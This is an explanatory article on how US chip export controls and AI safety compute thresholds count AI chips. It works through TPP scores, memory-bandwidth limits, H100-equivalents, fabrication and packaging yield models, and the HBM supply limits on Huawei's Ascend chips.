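# How compute thresholds and chip export controls should count usable AI chips: fabrication yield, older process nodes and stockpiles

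## What a compute threshold counts

A compute threshold is the amount of computing power at which a legal duty or prohibition begins. Governments use such thresholds mainly in export control and AI safety law. In export control, the threshold determines which AI chips a company needs a licence to sell abroad. In AI safety law, it determines which developers must publish safety plans, report accidents or assess how their models could be misused. The United States issued its first rule of this kind on advanced chips bound for China in October 2022, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A year later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold for the computing used to train an AI model. The law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats that order as the earliest working example.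 President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

"Compute", or computing power, can mean either the machines or the amount of arithmetic they have done. To count the machines, a regulator could count silicon entering a factory, chips leaving it, chips crossing a border, or chips running in a data centre. These counts can differ several times over when half the chips fail in manufacture or a buyer keeps thousands of them in a warehouse, so a limit that looks strict under one count may be loose under another.

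### Chips and operations

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A factory uses light and chemicals to form many copies of one circuit on the wafer, then cuts it into dies, each with one copy. The dies in AI chips are unusually large, so only a few dozen fit on a wafer, and a stray defect can ruin any of them. A packaging plant then mounts one or more good dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the dies running, and tests the result. The finished product is an accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100. The yield of a manufacturing step is the share of items started that come out usable. Packaging has its own yield, separate from that of die production, because a bad joint can waste working dies.

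Each generation of chip manufacturing is called a process node and is named with a number of nanometres, which once gave the size of the smallest features on the chip. GAO puts the leading edge at 65 nanometres in 2005 and 3 in 2022. Smaller features fit more computing into the same area of silicon and use less electricity for the same amount of computing. Two accelerators from different nodes can therefore differ greatly in performance and efficiency, even though each is one chip.

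A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one calculation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the operations that go into a task to the distance a car travels, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. The two units are easy to confuse in print because many writers use "FLOPs" for the plural and others use "FLOPS" for the rate. The difference matters in law because a chip has a fixed peak rate when it leaves the factory, whoever owns it and whether or not it is used, while the number of operations it performs depends on how long and how hard it runs. Real workloads also stay well below the peak rate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The share of the peak rate that a workload achieves is its utilisation.

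### From 1,000 wafers to a training run

An example with made-up round numbers shows how much the counts differ. Suppose a factory starts 1,000 wafers, each with room for 60 dies. Each accelerator needs two dies and has a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second.

| Stage | What drops out on the way to it | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | Nothing yet | 1,000 wafers, with room for 60,000 dies |
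| Good dies | Dies with fatal defects (half) | 30,000 dies |
| Packaged accelerators | Dies and memory that assembly ruins (one package in five) | 12,000 accelerators |
| Chips delivered | Accelerators still in the maker's warehouse (2,000) | 10,000 accelerators |
| Chips installed and powered | Accelerators waiting for racks, cooling or electricity (2,000) | 8,000 accelerators |
| Operations performed | Time that chips spend waiting (60%) | About 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days |

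With no failures, 1,000 wafers would have made 30,000 accelerators. An observer who knew only the number of wafers and forgot about yield would overstate the number of running accelerators almost fourfold.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and adjust for yield twice. A count of 12,000 finished, working accelerators already excludes the failures, so applying the example's two yields again, which multiply to 40%, would wrongly reduce the count to 4,800. An analyst needs yield to estimate a foreign factory's output from the wafers it processes, but a customs officer counting a crate of tested chips does not.

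The losses also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A defective die is usually lost for good, though manufacturers recover some by switching off the faulty units and selling the die in a lower-rated product, a practice called binning. The 4,000 accelerators that sit in warehouses or wait for electricity work perfectly. Once they have power, they would raise the number in operation by half without anyone starting another wafer. GAO reports that US officials put their 2022 and 2023 chip rules into force before the public had finished commenting, partly to prevent stockpiling.

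Shortages can also delay production at an earlier stage. If the factory has good dies but too little HBM, it stores the dies in a "die bank" until more memory arrives. In December 2024 the United States introduced a separate export control on HBM, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explained in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Counting only accelerators would miss stocks of dies and memory that a manufacturer could later use to make more accelerators.

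The choice of unit also matters, because a chip count leaves out speed. Suppose the factory used an older process node and its accelerators ran at half the speed. If yields stayed the same, every row of the table down to the 8,000 installed chips would stay the same, and only the last would change, to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. (In reality, yields and the number of dies that fit on a wafer would change too.) The usual fix is to add up rated performance instead of chips, or to convert it into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined rating. Rated performance still leaves out how long the chips run. Seven hundred of the example's accelerators running for a year would do about 32 times as much arithmetic as all 8,000 running for a day.

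### Where existing laws count

Laws and bills already use different rows of that table. US export rules start with the rating of a single chip, called total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of those operations. The example's accelerator, working with 16-bit numbers, would score 16,000. Under a rule of January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, reviews licence applications for China and Macau case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under a separate limit. The same rule also counts chips delivered, as shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

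A newer US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, measures total capacity. It covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, the rule is triggered by remote access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the scores of all the chips involved. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) calculates that this is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a figure of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both figures can be right, because the rule limits total performance and it takes fewer of the faster chips to reach the threshold.

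AI safety laws count compute at the last stage, as the operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act places its heavier duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26, according to the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn in *Beyond FLOPs*. New York also chose 10^26, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning of the model.

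The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). California's law has been in force since January 2026 and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The 100-day run in the example would cross the European threshold but stay well short of the American ones, which the same 8,000 chips would need almost a year to reach. If the owner split those 100 days equally among three models, none of them would cross any threshold.

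The *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would use the best chip that Chinese factories produce in volume to set the best chip that American companies may sell to China. It defines "volume" as enough to meet a quarter of demand. Congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package, but the SCALE Act was not among the three that Eastland named in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

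### What the count is for

Some of this variety is untidiness, but most of it comes from laws that are trying to do different things.

One aim of chip controls is to deny chips to a rival. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), said its chip rules were meant to restrict China's access to technologies that would modernise its armed forces. Under a rule like that, the exporter has to know before shipping a product whether it needs a licence. A rating for the single chip works well for this because it comes from the product's specifications, is the same for every unit, and doesn't depend on what the buyer already owns. For the same reason, it doesn't limit quantity. A buyer who cannot get one fast chip can often use several slower ones instead, though this takes more electricity and effort to make them work together.

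Capping a rival's total capacity is a separate aim. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar (2025), the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made two separate proposals: that American companies sell China only chips marginally better than the best it can make itself at commercial scale, and that the government limit China's aggregate computing power. The second would be much harder to enforce, because somebody has to add up all the computing power China can use.

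That includes chips in other countries. In the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced accelerators, yet they appeared free to rent time on them in data centres in places such as Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this gap as the reason for the November rule. It also includes chips that the rival makes at home. American sellers have no sales records for those, so an official may have to estimate their number from the number of wafers produced. Yield, which was irrelevant to counting chips at the border, then becomes one of the most important numbers in the estimate.

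Anyone setting a cap on capacity must also decide whether to count chips in storage. The SCALE Act would count hardware "installed" in the countries concerned, along with hardware that their companies can access remotely. Read literally, "installed" could exclude an accelerator still in its crate. Excluding stored chips seems reasonable for measuring what a country can compute this month, but a cap meant to limit what it could compute by next year should include them.

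A compute threshold for identifying AI models that need oversight counts the operations used in training. A training run of 10^26 operations is the same amount of arithmetic whether new chips finish it in a month or old ones take a year, and the developer can work out the total from its own records. Yield, process node and stockpiles therefore don't affect the count. The threshold's weakness is that the amount of arithmetic is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs and gets strong abilities with a fraction of the operations. They conclude that any such threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some risky ones.

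*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* concedes most of this and recommends using the threshold only as a filter to identify models that need a closer look, and updating it over time. The AI Act already works partly in this way. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may classify a model below the threshold as posing one. This is a fair defence of a rough measure, because a regulator who misjudges a model at first can revisit the decision. A rough count is harder to defend in export rules, because a chip shipped by mistake is hard to get back.

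At which stage between the wafer and the finished computation, then, and in what unit, should each kind of rule count?

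## The rated performance of a single chip

The smallest unit these rules count is one finished chip, which the United States measures by total processing performance (TPP). Larger counts start from the same score, so if TPP is inaccurate for one chip model, every total that includes that model is also inaccurate.

### How the score works

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced TPP in October 2023, a year after its first rule on AI chips. The earlier measure had used "operations" per second without defining an operation, and a commenter pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition either. The new formula sits in a technical note to export classification 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips on the US control list. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it comes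 to this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in neural networks. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed listed on the datasheet.

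The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but need less circuitry, and many AI chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Multiplying the speed by the bit length cancels out this difference. In the Bureau's example, a chip reaches a score of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the two inputs have different bit lengths, the score uses the longer one.

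Manufacturers advertise many speeds for the same chip, so the note also specifies which one to use. Exporters take the theoretical peak, which the Bureau assumes to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's literature. They use the speed for dense arithmetic, in which the chip carries out every multiplication, rather than sparse arithmetic, which skips some multiplications by zero and gives a higher figure. If different number formats give different scores, exporters use the highest.

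The formula does not depend on whether the chip is a graphics processor. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, checked more than 900 chip products against the criteria and concluded that even a CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, would need an export licence if it exceeded them.

### Scores for real chips

Nvidia lists the main version of the H100, for example, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, and according to a footnote on another H100 datasheet, Nvidia (2024), speeds are half as high without it. The dense speed is therefore 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives 15,832. The 16-bit speed is 1,979 trillion with sparsity and about 990 trillion without it, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives about the same result.

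The number 1,979 is therefore both the dense 8-bit speed and the sparse 16-bit speed. Multiplying it by 16 gives 31,664, which is double the right answer.

The table applies the same steps to other chips. The B300 belongs to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's. The figures for the B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950 come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, and the rest are the manufacturers' published specifications. The last column gives memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between the memory and the processor each second, which is not used in calculating TPP.

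| Chip | Dense peak, trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 8.0 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 16 | 20,912 | 6.0 |
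| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 | 16 | 12,800 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 4.0 |

Some of these scores are very close to a legal threshold. A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if it scores 4,800 or more, which is just below the A100's score. A second tier of control starts at 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area. The H20 scores 32 points below 2,400. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire describes the H20 as a degraded H200.

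The scores are less exact than they look. Huawei has also published a speed of 752 trillion for the 910C, which would lower its score to 12,032. The name "H100" covers several products. A datasheet from Nvidia (2023) lists the PCIe version, which plugs into a standard server slot, at 1,513 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, for a score of only 12,104. The Nvidia sheet with the sparsity footnote gives rounder speeds, which would put the two versions at 16,000 and 12,800. A difference of 1 percent rarely matters, but the MI325X is only 88 points below the limit of 21,000 in the January 2026 rule, so rounding its speed up by 1 percent would put it over.

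### Defective, disabled and combined dies

Chipmakers expect defects and design around them. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 identical processing blocks, but the main version uses only 132, so a die with 12 defective blocks can still become a full H100. The PCIe version uses 114 blocks and runs them more slowly. Each working block in the main version adds about 120 points to the score, so a die with all 144 blocks working at the same speed would score roughly 17,270.

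The rating of a binned chip thus already reflects its defects. Suppose a factory makes ten dies. Six score 16,000, two have lost a quarter of their units and score 12,000, and two are useless. The ratings of the eight chips it can sell add up to 120,000. An analyst who assumed a yield of 80 percent and gave all eight usable chips the full rating would get 128,000.

It is harder to decide whether to count a unit that works but that the manufacturer has switched off, perhaps to create a cheaper model or to get under an export limit. The Bureau did not address disabled units in either version of its technical note, and the wording is ambiguous. Exporters must add up "all processing units on the integrated circuit" at the highest rate theoretically possible, which could include disabled units. But the Bureau also assumes that this rate is the one the manufacturer advertises, and manufacturers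 advertise only the performance of the units they leave on. Excluding disabled units is the practical reading, since including them would mean counting blocks on an H100 that may not work.

How much this matters depends on how the manufacturer disables the units. Some manufacturers burn out a fuse, a tiny link in the circuit that a buyer has no practical way to restore. Others use firmware, software stored on the device, which a buyer can replace. Many owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950, a 2010 graphics card, switched on its disabled units by loading the firmware of a more expensive model.

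The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) closes a small part of this gap. Applicants must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must confirm the performance of each shipment, which it can do by testing a sample. But a laboratory that only runs the chips as delivered would still measure the locked performance. An export limit ought to count any unit that the buyer could turn back on.

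The rating describes a finished chip, so it is also hard to use earlier in production. Each of the Ascend 950's two compute dies contributes about 4,000 points, which is below the 4,800 line, although the finished chip is far above it. The separate test for small, dense chips would probably still catch the single die. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a customer could order dies from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and have another firm assemble them into a product over the limit. Foundries may also struggle to work out a chip's speed from its design file, and contracts can stop them from looking. The Bureau therefore turned to criteria that foundries can check, such as the process node and the number of transistors.

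### Equal scores, unequal chips

The two versions of the Ascend 950 show that TPP leaves out memory bandwidth. They share a compute die and a TPP of 8,000, but the 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth of the 950PR. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably built the 950PR around slower, more plentiful memory because it could not get enough HBM.

A language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, illustrates the effect of this difference. At 8 bits each, the parameters fill 70 gigabytes. The chip first processes the user's prompt, in a phase called prefill. This takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens needs about 1.4 × 10^15 operations. Because the chip processes many tokens together, it seldom has to wait for memory. At peak speed, either Ascend would finish in 1.4 seconds.

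The chip then generates the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode, and must read all 70 gigabytes from memory again for each token. The 950PR can do that at most 23 times a second and the 950DT 57 times. So the 950DT can produce text for a single user about two and a half times as fast as the 950PR, even though the two chips have the same legal rating.

The H20 benefits from the same effect. It has 15 percent of the H100's score but more bandwidth, so in this example it could generate 57 tokens a second, against 48 for the H100. But it would take 4.7 seconds to process the prompt, against 0.7 for the H100.

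But this comparison favours the H20 because it assumes one user. Companies usually serve many users at once, and a chip can fetch the parameters once and use them to generate a token for each user. On these figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users. The H100 reaches its limit at about 295, where it generates nearly seven times as many tokens per second as the H20 can. Long conversations shift the balance back towards the H20, since the chip must also fetch a separate record of each conversation, which users can't share. TPP is a reasonable guide to performance in prefill and in training, which is also heavy on arithmetic, but it can be badly wrong for decode.

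Low-precision formats cause a different problem. Multiplying speed by bit length works if halving the number of bits doubles the speed, but the B300 runs 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit. Its 8-bit speed of about 4,500 trillion operations per second would give a score of 36,000, and its 4-bit speed gives 54,000. The highest score counts, so for a developer who works only in 8 bits, the chip's rating is 50% higher than its performance on that work justifies.

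TPP can also understate a chip's relative performance. The 950PR has half the TPP of an H100, but its peak speed on a model compressed to 4 bits is slightly higher, at 2,000 trillion operations per second. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so its peak on the same model is still 1,979 trillion.

Real workloads also fall short of the theoretical peak by different amounts on different manufacturers' chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further below their ratings than Nvidia's, because Nvidia's software is more mature. But if a legal limit were based on measured speed, a chip's score would change with every software release, and a manufacturer could get a low score by shipping a chip with poor software, then improve the software after the sale. An exporter can calculate the theoretical peak before shipping, and it doesn't change afterwards, so it seems the better measure for a licensing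 rule even though it is less realistic.

### The second limit in the January 2026 rule

Leaving out memory bandwidth is harder to excuse, because it is also a fixed property of the hardware and the Bureau could have included it from the start. In January 2026 the Bureau paired the TPP limit of 21,000 with a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second on total memory bandwidth. Applications for chips that don't meet both limits face a presumption of denial.

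The Bureau gave no technical reason for these two limits in the Federal Register. Both chips it named as examples, the H200 and the MI325X, fall below them. The TPP limit is less than half a percent above the MI325X's score, and the bandwidth limit is about 8 percent above its bandwidth. Officials seem to have chosen the chips first and then set the limits to include them.

It makes sense to limit both TPP and memory bandwidth. With a limit on TPP alone, a manufacturer could combine the H200's processors with the B300's memory. The resulting chip would still score 15,832 and pass, but it would generate text for a single user about as fast as a B300. The bandwidth limit blocks this chip because its memory runs at 8 terabytes per second. A bandwidth limit alone would allow the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China. The H200 has 20 percent more bandwidth than the B30A, according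 to McGuire, but the B30A would have a TPP of roughly 27,000 because it has about half the processing power of a B300.

The second limit is generous, though. A chip just under both limits would have a third more rated arithmetic performance than an H100 and almost twice the memory bandwidth.

The definition of memory bandwidth is fairly tight. Exporters must add the bandwidth of the HBM inside the package to that of any ordinary memory outside it. They may leave out memory that the chip reaches through its links to other chips, provided they include that traffic in a separate figure for interconnect bandwidth. They must report this figure and the amount of memory in the package, but the rule doesn't cap either. A designer who could make remote memory fast enough would therefore have some room to get around the bandwidth limit.

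### H100-equivalents

Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's TPP by the H100's 15,832 and multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch AI uses this method to convert its estimate of Huawei's 2026 production from 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Recalculating the total from about 1.07 million Ascend 950s at 0.51 each and 430,000 Ascend 910Cs at 0.81 each gives roughly 890,000.

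How many chips of one kind equal one of another depends on what the analyst compares, so the next table converts one chip of each kind in four ways. The third column assumes a model compressed to 4 bits, which the H100 and H20 have to run at their 8-bit speed.

| Chip | By TPP | By peak speed at 8 bits | By peak speed on a 4-bit model | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
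| B300 | 3.41 | 2.27 | 6.82 | 2.39 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.48 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 1.19 |

An H20 can count as anything from a seventh of an H100 to slightly more than one, and a B300 as anything from 2.3 to 6.8 H100s. Each conversion is valid for a different kind of work, so a figure in H100-equivalents means little unless its author explains the method. The figure also depends on which version of the H100 is used. By TPP, a thousand 950PRs equal about 505 of the main version or 661 of the PCIe version.

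McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, compared with 81 percent based on its rated performance. Using the measured figure for the 910Cs alone would cut the retraced total for Huawei from about 890,000 H100-equivalents to about 800,000, even though the number of chips would stay the same.

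## Fabrication yield: from wafers to working accelerators

Every conversion into H100-equivalents starts from a number of finished chips. When a rival makes chips domestically, outsiders usually have to estimate that number from wafer counts, and the estimate depends heavily on yield.

### What a yield figure measures

A yield is a fraction, and people who quote one often leave out what they divided by what.

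Manufacturers measure die yield by testing each die with fine probes while it is still part of the wafer, and packaging yield by testing the whole accelerator after assembly. Multiplying the two gives the combined yield. Journalists use "the chip's yield" for any of the three.

People also disagree about which dies count as good. A speck of dirt can cut a wire and ruin a die. A die can also work correctly but run too slowly or need more voltage than the design allows. A die with one dead block counts as good only if the maker includes every die it can sell, including binned parts, rather than just flawless ones.

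The Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI chip in 2024, shows how much confusion this can cause. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, a Korean newspaper put its yield at 20 percent, but translation programs disagreed about whether the other four out of five chips were unusable or merely had defects. Tom's Hardware guessed that a fifth were flawless and that Huawei could sell many of the others with some cores switched off.

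The same thing happened in English in December 2025, when Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20 percent for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* describes this as one usable chip in five. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes it as one in five meeting every target, including speed and voltage, with some of the rest good enough for lesser products.

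### From a wafer to good dies

The number of dies that fit on a wafer is roughly:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. (The formula ignores the gaps where the saw cuts, so real numbers are slightly lower.)

The 910B's die measures 665 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has the area of about 106 such dies, but about 26 are lost to the wafer's round edge, which leaves about 80 candidate dies.

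The simplest estimate of how many of them work is the Poisson model:

Y = exp(−A × D)

D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre, so A × D is the average number per die. If defects occur randomly and independently, the formula gives the chance that a die has none. A 665 square millimetre die covers 6.65 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, it has 0.665 fatal defects on average, and 51 percent of dies have none. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, only 26 percent have none.

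Because the area is in the exponent, large dies suffer most. The table applies both formulas to four sizes of die.

| Die | Area, mm² | Candidates per wafer | Good dies at 0.1 defects per cm² | Good dies at 0.2 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 107 | 596 | 536 (90%) | 481 (81%) |
| Ascend 950 compute die | 400 | 143 | 96 (67%) | 64 (45%) |
| Ascend 910B die | 665 | 80 | 41 (51%) | 21 (26%) |
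| Near the largest size that chipmaking tools can print | 800 | 65 | 29 (45%) | 13 (20%) |

If the defect density doubles, the maker of the phone chip loses a tenth of its good dies and the maker of the 910B loses almost half. A yield figure therefore means little without the die size. News stories often compare the yields of SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes most of the country's advanced chips, with those of Taiwan's TSMC. Such a comparison can be very misleading if one figure is for a phone chip and the other is for an accelerator.

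Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 percent for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, an 800 square millimetre die would have a yield of 12 percent. The 910B's die would have a yield of 18 percent, close to the worst figures reported for Ascend chips. A factory can therefore have a viable business making phone chips and still struggle to make accelerators on the same process.

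The Poisson model is pessimistic about large dies, because real defects cluster. A scratch may put ten defects on one die and spare its neighbours, which wastes fewer dies than ten defects scattered across the wafer. Murphy's model allows for this by letting the defect density vary from place to place:

Y = ((1 − exp(−A × D)) / (A × D))²

Murphy's model gives the 910B's die a yield of 53 percent at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, against 51 percent from Poisson, and 31 percent at 0.2, against 26 percent. If Epoch AI had used Murphy's model and the same 70 percent yield for the phone chip, its estimate of 12 percent would have been 17 percent. The choice of model hardly matters when dies are small or defects are few, but it matters a good deal for large dies on a process with many defects, whose yields export officials most want to estimate.

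A designer who can't reduce the defects can shrink the die. Epoch AI notes that Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950, and thinks yield was the likely reason. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields. In the table's worse case, one wafer supplies enough good dies for 32 Ascend 950s or about 11 Ascend 910Cs. Each 950 has a lower rating, 8,000 points of TPP against 12,800, but the wafer's combined rating still nearly doubles. (This assumes equal defect densities, although the 950 uses a newer process.)

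Redundancy is the other remedy. Suppose identical blocks make up 70 percent of a 665 square millimetre die, and the chip still works with up to two defects in those blocks because the maker can switch off the affected ones. The remaining 30 percent of the die must be free of defects. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, that 30 percent is free of defects 67 percent of the time, and the identical blocks have no more than two defects 93 percent of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives a yield of 63 percent.

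So the same wafer has a yield of 26 percent if the factory counts only flawless dies and 63 percent if it counts all usable ones. These proportions are invented, but they show how much a yield estimate could depend on the translation of one Korean sentence.

### Packaging two dies

The 910C contains two dies. The packaging plant can test dies before pairing them and throw out the bad ones, so a bad die doesn't waste a good one. If the plant paired dies without testing them, the share of working pairs would be the die yield squared, or only 7 percent at a die yield of 26 percent.

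A hundred wafers with 80 candidate dies each, at a yield of 26 percent, supply about 2,120 good dies, or 1,060 pairs. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80 percent for Huawei, which would leave about 850 working accelerators. An analyst who squared the die yield would get about 220 instead.

Testing the dies first doesn't prevent packaging losses, because the damage happens after the dies have passed. These losses are also more expensive, since a failed 910C package can waste two good dies and eight stacks of HBM.

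Squaring the die yield is right for stacking one logic die on top of another, which Huawei plans to do later. One way to do this is to bond two complete wafers face to face before anyone can pick out the good dies, so some good dies end up bonded to bad ones. Epoch AI calculates that at the defect density in its example, half of two-die stacks would work if made from phone dies, but only about 1 percent if made from 800 square millimetre dies. It doesn't expect a stacked Ascend before 2030.

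Two yield figures from Reuters may also reflect a squared die yield. In *Huawei aims to mass-produce newest AI chip in early 2025*, Potkin reported yields of around 50 percent for the 910B and 20 percent for the 910C, which holds two dies of the 910B type. Two dies at 50 percent each and a packaging yield of 80 percent would give exactly 20 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). The source may have been describing whole packages made from dies that had not been properly tested, or someone may have calculated the figure instead of measuring it. Early production problems with a new product could also explain the gap.

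### The scarcest input

A packaging plant needs dies and memory together, so whichever runs out first sets the output. For a chip like the 910C:

accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packages the plant can assemble)

Suppose the maker with 2,120 good dies has only 4,000 stacks of HBM. It can assemble 500 packages, of which 400 work, and it has 1,120 good dies left over. If engineers then halve the defect density, the number of good dies rises to about 4,100, but the extra dies go unused and output stays at 400. The die yield would have to drop below 12.5 percent before the supply of dies limited output. Raising the packaging yield from 80 to 90 percent, however, would add 50 accelerators, because fewer stacks of memory would end up in failed packages.

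Huawei seems to have been in this position in 2025. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC to produce enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They expected Huawei to ship only about 805,000 accelerators because it didn't have the HBM for more. They also point out that, in trade talks with the United States, China asked for looser controls on HBM and the tools for making it. It didn't ask for looser controls on lithography machines, which print the circuits on a wafer, or for more access to TSMC.

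Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, would produce about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so even the low end of that range is possible only if no packages are lost to defects. With a packaging yield of 80 percent, 2 million stacks would be enough for 200,000 working 910Cs.

HBM also has a yield, because each stack contains several layers of memory and one bad joint can ruin it. If 98 percent of layers bond successfully, 85 percent of eight-layer stacks and 78 percent of twelve-layer stacks will work. Late in 2026, CXMT's yield for HBM3E, a recent generation of this memory, was only about 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at South Korea's SK hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. If HBM is the scarce input, raising CXMT's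 yield from 25 to 50 percent would double the number of accelerators its memory can support, while the same improvement in SMIC's die yield would not add any accelerators.

But die yield is irrelevant only while something else is scarcer, and in 2024 it apparently still mattered. Potkin reported that low yields had forced Huawei to cut its targets for the 910B, and that by July ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had received fewer than 30,000 of the more than 100,000 it ordered that year. Designers can also change which input is scarce. Epoch AI still treats HBM as the main limit on Huawei in 2026, yet half of the 1.5 million chips in its estimate are 950PRs, which it thinks use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory. Tom's Hardware, however, describes the 950PR's memory as HBM and notes that Huawei doesn't say who makes it. If Epoch AI is right about the memory, more good dies could mean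 more 950PRs.

Yield also affects what a foundry chooses to make. Patel and colleagues explain that SMIC gave Ascend dies a fairly small share of its capacity because phone chips made more business sense given their better yields.

### Published yields for Chinese AI chips

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to nearly 40 percent, from 20 percent a year earlier, and was aiming for 60 percent, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025). The newspaper defined yield as the percentage of functional chips, in a passage quoted by the technology site Wccftech. Morgan Stanley analysts expected a lower yield of 30 percent for SMIC's AI chips by the end of 2025. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* says that forecast became public through a snippet on social media.

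| Date | Chip | Yield | Original source | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Ascend 910B | 20% | Korean newspaper, via Tom's Hardware | Unclear: usable or flawless |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910B | About 50% | Reuters (Potkin) | "Fully functional" chips |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910C | About 20% | Reuters (Potkin) | "Fully functional" chips |
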